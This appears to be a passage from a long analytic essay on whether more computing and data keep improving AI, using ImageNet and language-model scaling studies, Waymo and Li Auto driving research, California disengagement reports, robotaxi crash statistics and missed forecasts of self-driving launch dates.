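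The same models score much higher when the images are labeled more carefully. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, used a subset of images with every valid label listed, on which the best models were already right more than 97% of the time. They checked by hand each answer still marked wrong and found that nearly half weren't mistakes, although 40% were obviously wrong. Peychev, Müller and colleagues, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, also report accuracy above 95% on newer sets of labels. The field had therefore brought error below 5% on a fairer test without a billion-dollar training run. But this target was easier than the one Thompson and colleagues had set, so reaching it doesn't refute their curve.

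Wrong labels also distort the exponent. Suppose that six percentage points of the error come from wrong labels, which more computing cannot fix. If the published error rate falls from 11.5% to 9.0%, the error that computing can fix falls from 5.5% to 3.0%. That is a 45% reduction, but the published rate has fallen by only 22%. A power law fitted to the published rate would make computing look much less useful than it was, and the distortion would grow as the models improved.

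### The falling price of the same result

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown fixed a level of accuracy and measured how much less computing it took to reach each year. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that brought deep learning to prominence in 2012. AlexNet's top five guesses include the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures.

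"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020) calculated how much computing newer networks needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy when retrained, multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less computing than AlexNet, and ShuffleNet, in 2018, needed 25 times less. EfficientNet needed 44 times less in 2019, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much computing per pass. On average, the computing required halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper over the same period.

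The figure of 44 depends on some details of the tests. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Changing how the newer networks' learning rate fell during training often altered their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. But Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same pace at ResNet-50's much higher accuracy, where the computing required fell tenfold in about four years. In translation, it fell 61-fold in three years.

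Hernandez and Brown's results are compatible with those of Thompson and colleagues. In the power-law formula given earlier, better methods could lower k every year and leave the exponent a unchanged. Reaching a given error rate would then take less computing each year, but lowering the error rate within any one year would still require the steep increase in computing set by a. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less computing than it had originally, but doing much better than the best model of 2019 still required an extremely large amount.

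Thompson and colleagues estimated both effects together in their revised paper. The base-ten logarithm of the ImageNet error fell by 0.065 for every tenfold increase in computing and by 0.022 for every year that passed. Halving an error rate lowers that logarithm by 0.301, so the time it takes depends on how fast the computing grows:

| Growth in computing per model | Years to halve the error |
|---|---|
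| None | 14 |
| Doubles every year | 7 |
| Grows tenfold every year | 3.5 |

The bottom row uses the rate at which the largest AI systems of all kinds grew from 2012 to 2019, according to the same paper. At that rate progress looks fast, even though a halving that relied on computing alone would take over 40,000 times as much computing power. Much of the growth came from running more machines for longer. AlexNet trained on two processors for five or six days, and a 2019 model called NoisyStudent trained on about 1,000 for six days. Growth like that can't continue for long. If hardware prices stayed the same, a $1 million training run that grew tenfold every year would cost $10 trillion after seven years.

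The fitted model implies that three years of better methods are worth a tenfold increase in computing. At Hernandez and Brown's pace, the same gain takes about four and a half years. Hernandez and Brown think their estimate understates progress in AI as a whole, because it starts when a network first reaches a result and leaves out the advance that made the result possible. But they chose tasks with heavy investment and universally agreed progress, so the estimate could overstate progress on other tasks. Thompson and colleagues add that better methods might help people repeat old results more than set new records.

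Prices can fall faster than computing requirements. Hernandez and Brown cite a public competition to train an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy at the lowest cost. The starting price was $2,323, and within a year an entrant had done it for $12.60. That 184-fold drop reflects cheaper cloud computing and better use of the processors as well as better methods.

Neither study's curves include the effort behind the efficiency gains. Hernandez and Brown report that yearly private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think this growth was probably important for keeping up the pace. They compare this with Moore's law, which by one estimate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s. The computing power needed for a given result could therefore have halved every 16 months even as returns to additional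 researchers diminished.

### Language models

Language models improved along a similar curve. Developers train them to predict the next word or part of a word, and measure them by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right continuation a probability of about 14%, and one with a loss of 1 gives it about 37%.

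Early in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that this loss falls as a power law in computing power over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters.

If the exponent is 0.05, for example, doubling the computing power lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. But Hernandez and Brown report that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, which would lower the loss by 47% at that exponent.

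Small improvements in loss can also matter more than they seem to. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the probability the model gives each correct word rises by only about 10%. Those gains multiply, so the probability of a 100-word passage rises about 22,000-fold. The loss alone is therefore a poor guide to which tasks a model can do. According to *Technical Performance* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), new models now reach top scores within months on tests meant to stay hard for years.

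### Waymo's measurements for driving

In 2020, nobody had published a comparable curve for driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) produced one at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of recorded driving, all from trips on which a safety driver was driving by hand.

Their networks work from a list of road users, lane lines and traffic lights rather than from camera images. Waymo's other software produces this list from sensor data. The network gets five seconds of this history and predicts how eight road users, such as the car itself, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, will move over the next 11 seconds. It predicts in small steps, much as a language model writes a sentence, so Baniodeh and colleagues could measure it with the same cross-entropy loss used for language models.

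They trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on seven budgets of computing. For each budget they looked for the size of network that gave the lowest loss, because a network that is too large sees too few examples before the budget runs out, and one that is too small can't learn enough from them. The best choices followed these power laws:

best network size ∝ computing^0.63

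best number of training examples ∝ computing^0.44

With ten times the computing power, the best network is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. A company that uses more computing power therefore needs more driving data. A thousandfold increase would require about 21 times as many examples. A company that had already used all of its recordings would need about 21 times as much driving, unless it could reuse the old recordings without much loss.

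The lowest loss at each budget also fell roughly as a power law in computing, but the points curved away from the straight line and flattened out. A formula with a floor fitted them much better:

loss = a × computing^b + L∞

Here b is negative, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. If L∞ is above zero, each halving of the loss requires multiplying computing power by a larger factor than the last. Once L∞ makes up more than half of the loss, no amount of computing power can halve the loss again.

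A floor like this needn't mean that driving performance has stopped improving. Some of the loss must remain because people are unpredictable, and no network can always know whether a driver at a junction will turn left or right. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest other causes that Waymo could address. Their dataset was limited, many of its examples overlapped, and the networks may have seen the same examples more than once. The list of road users also leaves out details that a camera would show, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. The curve doesn't show which of these causes produce the floor.

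In an open-loop test, a network predicts a recorded trip. This is easier than driving, because the recording continues in the same way however bad the prediction is. In a closed-loop test, the network's actions change what happens next, so a small mistake can put the car in a situation the training data didn't cover. Several earlier studies had found that networks with better open-loop scores didn't necessarily drive better.

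Baniodeh and colleagues tested this by giving their networks a route and letting them drive in 30-second simulated scenes, chosen to be interesting and varied. Ten times a second, the network generated 128 possible paths, and the system picked one to follow. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as a power law in training compute, again with a floor. The researchers think earlier studies missed this because those studies compared networks that differed in design and training as well as size.

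This is the best direct evidence against the claim that more resources had stopped improving self-driving software. But the budgets spanned only a little more than two orders of magnitude, while the language-model curve held over seven. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that, for a related measure, establishing a power law would take a much wider range, and that a parabola fits those points better.

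### When more driving data stops helping

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, reached a less encouraging result. The researchers trained a network to plan a path directly from camera and laser sensor data by imitating human drivers. They varied the amount of training data from 10,000 short demonstrations to 4 million (about 30,000 hours of driving).

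The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, with an exponent of 0.188. Halving that distance therefore takes about 40 times as much data (2^(1/0.188)). Halving it from its level at 4 million demonstrations would take 160 million demonstrations, or about 1.2 million hours of driving, nearly three times as much as Waymo used.

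In closed-loop simulation, Zheng and colleagues found no such law. Scores for following the route and making good progress rose steadily with more data, but scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first and then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The researchers suggest that once the car follows a human path closely, a few more centimetres of accuracy rarely affect safety. Their two kinds of test used different scenes, with only 100 in simulation, so some of the difference in results may come from the tests. A safety score with a maximum also has to flatten near that maximum, as accuracy does.

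The engineers got much better returns when they chose which demonstrations to include. In a training set of 2 million demonstrations, they raised the number showing one rare kind of highway entry from 643 to 2,569 while keeping the total the same. The path error in that situation fell by 22.8%. By their general power law, quadrupling the entire training set would lower the average error by almost exactly as much, but it would take 6 million more demonstrations instead of about 1,900. For a second rare manoeuvre, about 17,000 extra examples cut the error by 32.9%. The engineers had to know which situations the system handled badly and find more recordings of them, so the method doesn't help with a situation that nobody has noticed.

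Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the network could handle situations missing from its training data. They removed every example of two types of situation, including steering round an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 demonstrations, the network did worse in the missing situations than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the gap had closed, and the network steered round highway obstacles better than it handled some situations in its training data. It had apparently combined what it learned from driving fast and from avoiding obstacles at low speed. This is some evidence against the long-tail model's assumption that a car must learn each rare situation separately, although both missing situations were made of very familiar parts.

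Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found an even earlier plateau. They trained a network to copy human drivers using scenes from a public Waymo dataset, and its results in simulation improved little after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or about 50 hours of driving. Waymo's own networks kept improving with vastly more data, so 50 hours can't be a general limit on learning from driving data. The plateau more likely reflects this network, its training method and the scenes, which excluded traffic lights.

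Jeon and colleagues also trained a network by reinforcement learning, letting it drive in the simulator and learn from the results of its own actions. With at most 10,000 scenes, it had far fewer collisions than the imitating network and covered 99% of the distance to its goals. The change of method brought a large improvement with less recorded driving, so the imitation curve alone could have misled an observer into thinking the software was close to its limit. The simulator's computing replaced some of the data, so the total effort didn't necessarily fall.

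### From a curve to a car on the road

None of these curves measures crashes. Loss and path error are averages over mostly ordinary driving, so a rare disaster hardly affects them. Suppose that once in a million predictions, a network assigns a probability of only 0.005% to what happens next. This adds about 10 to the loss for that prediction but only 0.00001 to the average loss. Engineers could remove every such mistake without seeing any change in the curve.

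Jeon and colleagues looked for this kind of weakness inside their networks by training simple classifiers on the networks' internal values to extract their predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. As the training data grew, the networks' average scores improved and they got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still often detected the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside a network, its planned path generally became safer.

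The test data also contain very few crashes. By Templeton's rough figures for human drivers, 5.6 million miles of driving would include about 11 accidents reported to police and four with injuries. That is about one police-reported accident every 500,000 miles. At the average speed in Waymo's recordings, about 12.5 miles per hour, a car would have to drive nearly 5 million ordinary 30-second scenes to cover that distance. Testing on difficult scenes produces failures much sooner, but to estimate a crash rate, engineers then need to know how often such scenes occur on real roads.

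Training curves don't show the limit set by the car's own computer. A data centre can spend weeks training a network, but a car that makes a new plan every tenth of a second has to finish each one before it travels about three metres at 65 miles per hour. If Waymo's power law continued, using a thousand times as much computing power for training would make the best network about 80 times as large, and every car would have to run it.

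Baniodeh and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this, because the best driving network is about 50 times smaller than the best language model trained with the same computing power. They also found that a small network can match a larger one by generating more possible paths and grouping them. They tried between 8 and 1,024 paths, and beyond a certain point the extra paths took more computing power than a larger network would have needed for the same result.

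The cost of the car's computer also grows with the fleet. A company pays for a training run once, but a computer that costs $1,000 more adds $100 million to the cost of 100,000 cars. The computer's electricity use also reduces the car's range. Drawing an extra kilowatt for a ten-hour shift uses enough energy to drive an electric car 30 to 40 miles. Thompson and colleagues counted only training in their projections, so their very large figures leave out part of the cost of a product that runs in every car.

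## What road tests and robotaxi services show

Training curves and simulations omit most of what can happen on a street. The longest public record of self-driving cars on real roads comes from California, which began requiring companies to report disengagements in 2014.

### Waymo's disengagements

Waymo improved quickly at first. Its *Accelerating the pace of learning* reports 0.8 safety-related disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 and 0.2 in 2016. (These seem to include all reportable disengagements, because dividing that total by the miles driven gives the same rates.) Waymo (2019) reported the near-doubling mentioned earlier, to about 11,000 miles per disengagement in 2018.

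Accounts of the company's later filings extend the series. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data* covers 2019, Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021) covers 2020, *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021* covers 2021, Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* covers 2023, and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* covers 2025. Some of the mileages below are calculated from the published counts and rates.

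| Year | Test miles in California | Total test miles so far | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 0.4 million | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 1.1 million | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 1.4 million | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | 2.6 million | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 4.1 million | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 630,000 | 4.7 million | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 7.0 million | 7,900 |
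| 2023 | 3.7 million | over 10 million | 17,300 |
| 2025 | 3.3 million | over 14 million | 19,200 |

Between 2015 and 2019, total miles and miles per disengagement both grew about tenfold. On logarithmic axes, the five yearly points lie roughly along a line with a slope of 1, which is a power law with a = 1. The assumption that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work fits much worse, because the distance between disengagements quadrupled over the first 640,000 miles after 2015 but grew only 2.6-fold over the next three million.

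An exponent of 1 is a good result for Waymo. Each additional nine of reliability still takes ten times as much driving as the last, but it would take a hundred times as much in the long-tail model with s = 2. In that model, Waymo's driving between 2015 and 2019 would have improved the distance only about threefold.

Miles driven in California are a poor measure of Waymo's effort. The company drove about six million miles nationwide in 2018, five times its California total, and by then it had driven more than seven billion miles in simulation.

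### A reliability model and its forecasts

Robert Merkel, a software engineer at Monash University, had already fitted curves to the records up to 2017. In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (2018), he applied two models that engineers use to predict how often a program will fail as they find and fix its faults.

The better of the two was the Musa-Okumoto model. It assumes that the failure rate λ falls by the same proportion with each failure found:

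λ = λ₀ × e^(−θμ)

Here λ₀ is the rate at the start, μ is the number of failures so far, and θ determines how much each one helps. If the rate is per mile, it follows that

miles between failures = 1/λ₀ + θ × total miles

The distance between failures therefore rises linearly with total miles, much as Waymo's did until 2019. Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much driving as the last but the same number of repairs, which is consistent with Karpathy's claim that every nine takes a constant amount of work. At the end of 2017, Waymo's distance between disengagements was about 0.4% of its total miles, so θ was roughly 0.004 and each nine took about 580 disengagements.

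The other model, the Gompertz curve, is S-shaped. Failures turn up slowly at first, then faster, and then run out. Merkel fitted both models to the running total of disengagements at Waymo and at Cruise. The Musa-Okumoto curve's typical error was about 2.5 disengagements for each company, while the Gompertz curve's was 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. He then fitted both models to only the first two-thirds of the months to see whether they would predict the rest. The Musa-Okumoto curve's error rose only to 2.9 for Waymo, where it predicted too few disengagements, and 2.8 for Cruise, where it predicted too many. The software couldn't find a plausible Gompertz curve for those months.

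These small errors are less impressive than they look, because each month's running total includes all the earlier months, so a smooth curve can follow it closely. The later filings are a harder test. If the distance between disengagements had stayed at 0.4% of total miles, it would have been about 10,000 miles in 2018, 16,000 in 2019, 19,000 in 2020 and 28,000 in 2021. The first two are close to what Waymo reported. The reported figure for 2020 was more than 50% above the forecast, although it is based on only 21 disengagements, and the 2021 figure was less than a third of the forecast.

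Merkel had warned that his models assume a company doesn't change how or where it tests. Waymo's distance between disengagements fell by almost three-quarters in 2021, which the company attributed to a new vehicle. The consultancy IDTechEx suspected that the cause was more testing in San Francisco, which has dense traffic and many cyclists, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts*. Under either explanation, Waymo's software could have been improving throughout that year.

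### Why a good disengagement record can mislead

Cruise is the clearest example of how disengagement figures can mislead. Its distance between disengagements rose from about 12,200 miles in 2019 to 28,500 in 2020, and in 2023 it reported no disengagements at all for its cars with safety drivers. That same year, its driverless cars had 38 crashes that researchers later judged possibly serious enough to report to the police. In October 2023, Cruise stopped all driverless operation after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

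Waymo wrote in 2019 that it looked for difficult places, and that disengagements there were good because they revealed problems to fix. A company that does this will look worse on disengagement rate than one that repeats a familiar route. Merkel also warned that if regulators ever made the rate a condition of approval, companies might tell safety drivers not to intervene in marginal cases.

The count also mixes different kinds of failure. The Robot Report lists the causes of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017. Sixteen involved the car's perception and five its predictions of what other road users would do, but 13 were hardware problems. Better hardware would have reduced the count by up to a fifth without any progress in AI.

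In 2025, Zoox, which Amazon owns, averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement in its California tests, three times as many as Waymo. Nuro, which is supplying the technology for an Uber robotaxi, averaged 646 miles, down from 2,044 the year before. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group fighting Uber over a ballot measure on liability, presented Nuro's figure as proof that its cars weren't ready. Nuro's threefold drop deserves an explanation, but the ranking of companies means little, because Zoox's figure is based on 20 disengagements and the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) cautions that the reports aren't designed for comparing companies.

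Tesla owners have produced a similar statistic by logging when they take over from the company's driver-assistance system. These logs have the same weaknesses and some others. The drivers are volunteers with no common training in when to intervene, and they choose their own routes. Enthusiasts may avoid junctions where they know the car struggles, or return to them after each update to check for improvement.

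The largest gap in the California record is commercial service, for which companies never had to report disengagements. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows reported test miles falling from more than nine million to 4.5 million in the year to November 2024. But Waymo gave more than four million driverless rides in 2024, according to its *Year in review 2024* (2024), so the drop in test miles does not mean the industry was shrinking.

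### How large the robotaxi services have become

Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. It reached 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026. Weekly rides thus grew fivefold in the first year, fivefold again in the next eleven months, and twofold in the eleven months after that. Estimates still put them at about 500,000 in September 2026, half of Waymo's target for the end of the year.

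California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the rides, publishes more precise figures for that state. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows 3.9 million requests in the last quarter of 2025, 40% more than in the quarter before. Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of them, or about 3.7 million. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses the data for the third quarter of 2026:

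| Waymo in California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles without a rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Average length of a ride | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 |

September was Waymo's best month in the state, with 1,528,823 rides, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April. Ridership had been weak in July and August, and Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

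Nearly all of the extra miles were driven without a passenger. Total miles rose by 18%, while miles with a passenger rose by about 5%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, and that the return to freeways may have left them badly distributed. Measured by total miles, output grew rapidly that quarter, even though the number of rides fell.

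Counts of cities vary because people divide them differently. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gives 13 metropolitan areas for Waymo at the start of September 2026, lists 14 in a table, and says there are 15 if San José counts separately from San Francisco. The latest California filing covers 18 counties, up from five, but these are the counties where Waymo may operate, and the company says it will expand into them gradually.

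Herger's list adds up to at least 3,800 cars, and other estimates are close to 4,000. San Francisco has more than 1,200 and Los Angeles more than 900, while four cities have dozens each. The operating areas total about 1,600 square miles, compared with nearly 500 at the end of 2024.

His estimate of four million rides a month is almost certainly too high. He assumes that the 1,200 cars in San Francisco give 1.4 million rides a month and scales that up to the whole fleet. But all of California had only 1.53 million rides in its best month, with more than 2,100 cars. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be about 2.8 million a month, or 650,000 a week. They are probably less busy in cities where the service has just opened, so 500,000 to 600,000 a week is more plausible.

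Baidu is Waymo's nearest rival by driverless rides. It reported about 3.1 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly all in China, while Waymo gave about 2.7 million in California. There is little data to compare for Tesla and Zoox. A Tesla ride isn't driverless if an employee on board can stop the car, and Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that US operators other than Waymo publish few or no figures for the miles their cars drive.

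### Crashes compared with human drivers

A ride count shows that a service works well enough to sell. Whether it's safe depends on the crash rate, and Waymo is the only American operator with enough public data to calculate one. Its own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports these rates per million miles:

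| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

In the terms used earlier, Waymo is about 0.75 of a nine better than human drivers on injuries and about 1.3 nines better on serious injuries. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. The true reduction in serious-injury crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

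Waymo's researchers count its crashes regardless of fault, using reports that the company must file with the federal road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways. The researchers adjust these figures by giving more weight to the streets where Waymo drives most and by raising the number of injury crashes, because about 32% of them are not reported to the police.

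The advantage varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 93% fewer with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, provide the best outside check on Waymo's safety, though they had to use Waymo's own mileage data. Federal reports include scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report, so the three researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

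The question is subjective, but the researchers' answers match other evidence fairly well. Company reports mentioned the police in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". The results also vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

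The estimated safety benefit depends greatly on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but its 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on it. Teoh and colleagues' figures give a reduction of 76%, so we can be much more confident that there is a reduction than about how large it is.

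Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. In the insurance institute's sample, 31 of the 64 crashed cars had nobody inside, and 81% of those crashes caused damage but no injuries, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Waymo replies that airbags open even in empty cars, and that the airbag rate is lower by a similar proportion. Empty seats therefore probably don't explain most of the difference.

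Another objection is that robotaxis are new, well-maintained cars, while the human average includes old ones. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. NBC Bay Area reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance. Compared only with drivers of recent models, Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. But the human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so none of these studies shows that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

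Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a car with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't list deaths separately. In the insurance institute's data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads, or about six over Waymo's distance. The difference would be statistically convincing only if Waymo's cars had been in no more than one. Waymo is adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it should have a clearer answer within a year or two.

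### Remote help and failures without a crash

Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 205 miles. In the 2025 tests, they went more than 90 times as far between disengagements. The two events aren't equivalent, since a car may stop for advice when it is in no danger. But the comparison shows that a service can often rely on people even when its disengagement record looks excellent.

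The rate of these stops didn't change between the second and third quarters, so the amount of help grew with the miles driven. If the rate stays flat, Waymo will need more remote staff as the fleet grows, even if each worker costs little compared with a driver. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, especially when the cars were returning to freeways.

A more serious problem is that many cars may need help at once. An average hour in that quarter brought about 73 stops across the state. If a power cut made half of San Francisco's 1,200 cars ask for help at the same time, staff would face eight hours' worth of requests. Something like this happened in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city and Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some while waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. Koopman had described this kind of failure. Stopped cars can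 block an ambulance, but they hardly affect a crash rate because a stationary car rarely hurts anyone.

Federal investigators opened inquiries after Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The long tail of rare situations doesn't explain this failure well, because the situation arises every school day and every American driver has to learn the rule. Teoh and colleagues also mention a federal investigation into a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

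### What growth in rides says about returns to effort

Waymo's advantage over human drivers has hardly changed as its service has grown. An earlier comparison over 56 million miles, summarised by eWeek, found that Waymo had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at junctions. After nearly five times as many miles, the figures are 93% and 96%. Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern across separate studies, with 64% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2017, 55% fewer in 2024 and 68% fewer in their own study.

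Crash rates are a poor guide to further improvement in a car that is already good, so this is weak evidence of a plateau. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main cause of five of its 64 crashes and possibly of five more. It was standing still in 28 of the 64. If Waymo's car caused all ten and made such mistakes a tenth as often, the total would fall from 64 to about 55, a drop of only 14%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. Other people's driving limits how far the crash rate can fall, much as their unpredictability limits how low the training curves can go.

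The collision rate in California's broader count, which includes any contact, fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026 to its lowest in seven quarters. Some of the drop may be due to better software, but it may also be due to where and when the additional empty cars were driving. The lower rate therefore needs to last for several more quarters before it counts as evidence of progress.

The number of rides is a different measure again, because Waymo can double it by putting twice as many cars on the same streets, with no change in the software, if enough people want to travel. That requires permission and money, which investors have supplied. In August 2023, when Waymo was giving perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 rides a week, it received the last of four state approvals for its California service, the one for commercial driverless rides. It could then expand over the next two years without its software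 becoming many times better, because it was allowed to sell what it had already built and could afford the cars.

Money and permits can't fully explain the success of robotaxi services, because Cruise had both and lost its service after one crash. Waymo has also kept its crash rate low while moving into harder places. If a company adds new streets and its failures per mile stay flat, its technology has probably improved.

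The best sign of good returns to effort may be how quickly Waymo now adds cities. It opened its public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then in Tampa, San Diego and Denver all on 1 September 2026. Opening three cities at once would have been extremely expensive if each had needed its own long list of fixes, as the pessimistic version of the long-tail argument implies. But the three new services have only dozens of cars each, and Waymo doesn't publish how many engineers or test miles each city took.

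## How forecasts of deployment dates slipped

Waymo added cities quickly in 2026, but in 2020 driverless cars were best known for being late. Cross had cited the delays as a sign of AI's limits. How late the cars were depends on whose forecast we start from and what that person predicted.

### Assisted driving, one area and anywhere

Some of the dates were for assisted driving. In *Prediction*, VanderMey (2015) listed General Motors' plan to launch a hands-free system called Super Cruise in 2016 among the coming year's big strides for self-driving cars. GM launched it in 2017, and drivers using it still have to watch the road.

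Other forecasts gave dates for driverless service in one area. In August 2016, Ford announced that it would have a car with no steering wheel in a ride service by 2021. It closed Argo AI in 2022 without having put such a car into service.

The boldest forecasts were for cars that could drive anywhere. In *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, Korosec (2015) reported Musk's estimate that Tesla was two years away from a car that could drive itself in any condition on any road.

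Confusing the first small-scale services with cars that can drive anywhere can make a forecast seem to slip much further than it did. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo, once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a post from May 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared this with Urmson's later remark that the cars would come onto the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this as Urmson's date for cars that can drive anywhere. But a reader replied with a fuller quotation from April 2019, in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50. He was right about the small-scale services, since Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco well before April 2024.

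The table lists the three products separately. Musk's later dates come from Brooks's 2019 post and Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021). The 2025 entries come from Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), and the target for weekly rides comes from Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026).

| Product | Who, and when | Prediction or target | For | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
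| Assisted | General Motors, 2015 | Hands-free highway driving | 2016 | Launched in 2017 |
| One area | Paul Christiano, early 2016 | Ride services in ten US cities, at even odds | July 2023 | February 2026 |
| One area | Ford, August 2016 | Car with no steering wheel in a ride service | 2021 | Missed |
| One area | Urmson, March 2018 | Tens of thousands of cars | 2020 or 2021 | Missed |
| One area | Urmson, April 2019 | Small-scale services | 2024 | Happened |
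| One area | Musk, October 2025 | 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Cut to about 60 in November |
| One area | Waymo, 2025 | Five more US cities | 2026 | Happened by 24 February |
| One area | Waymo, February 2026 | Over a million rides a week | End of 2026 | About half that in the latest figures |
| Anywhere | Urmson, about 2015 | No need for his son to have a licence | 2020 | Missed |
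| Anywhere | Musk, December 2015 | Any road, any condition | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Anywhere | Musk, 2016 | Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed |
| Anywhere | Musk, 2017 | Safe to sleep in the car | About 2019 | Missed |
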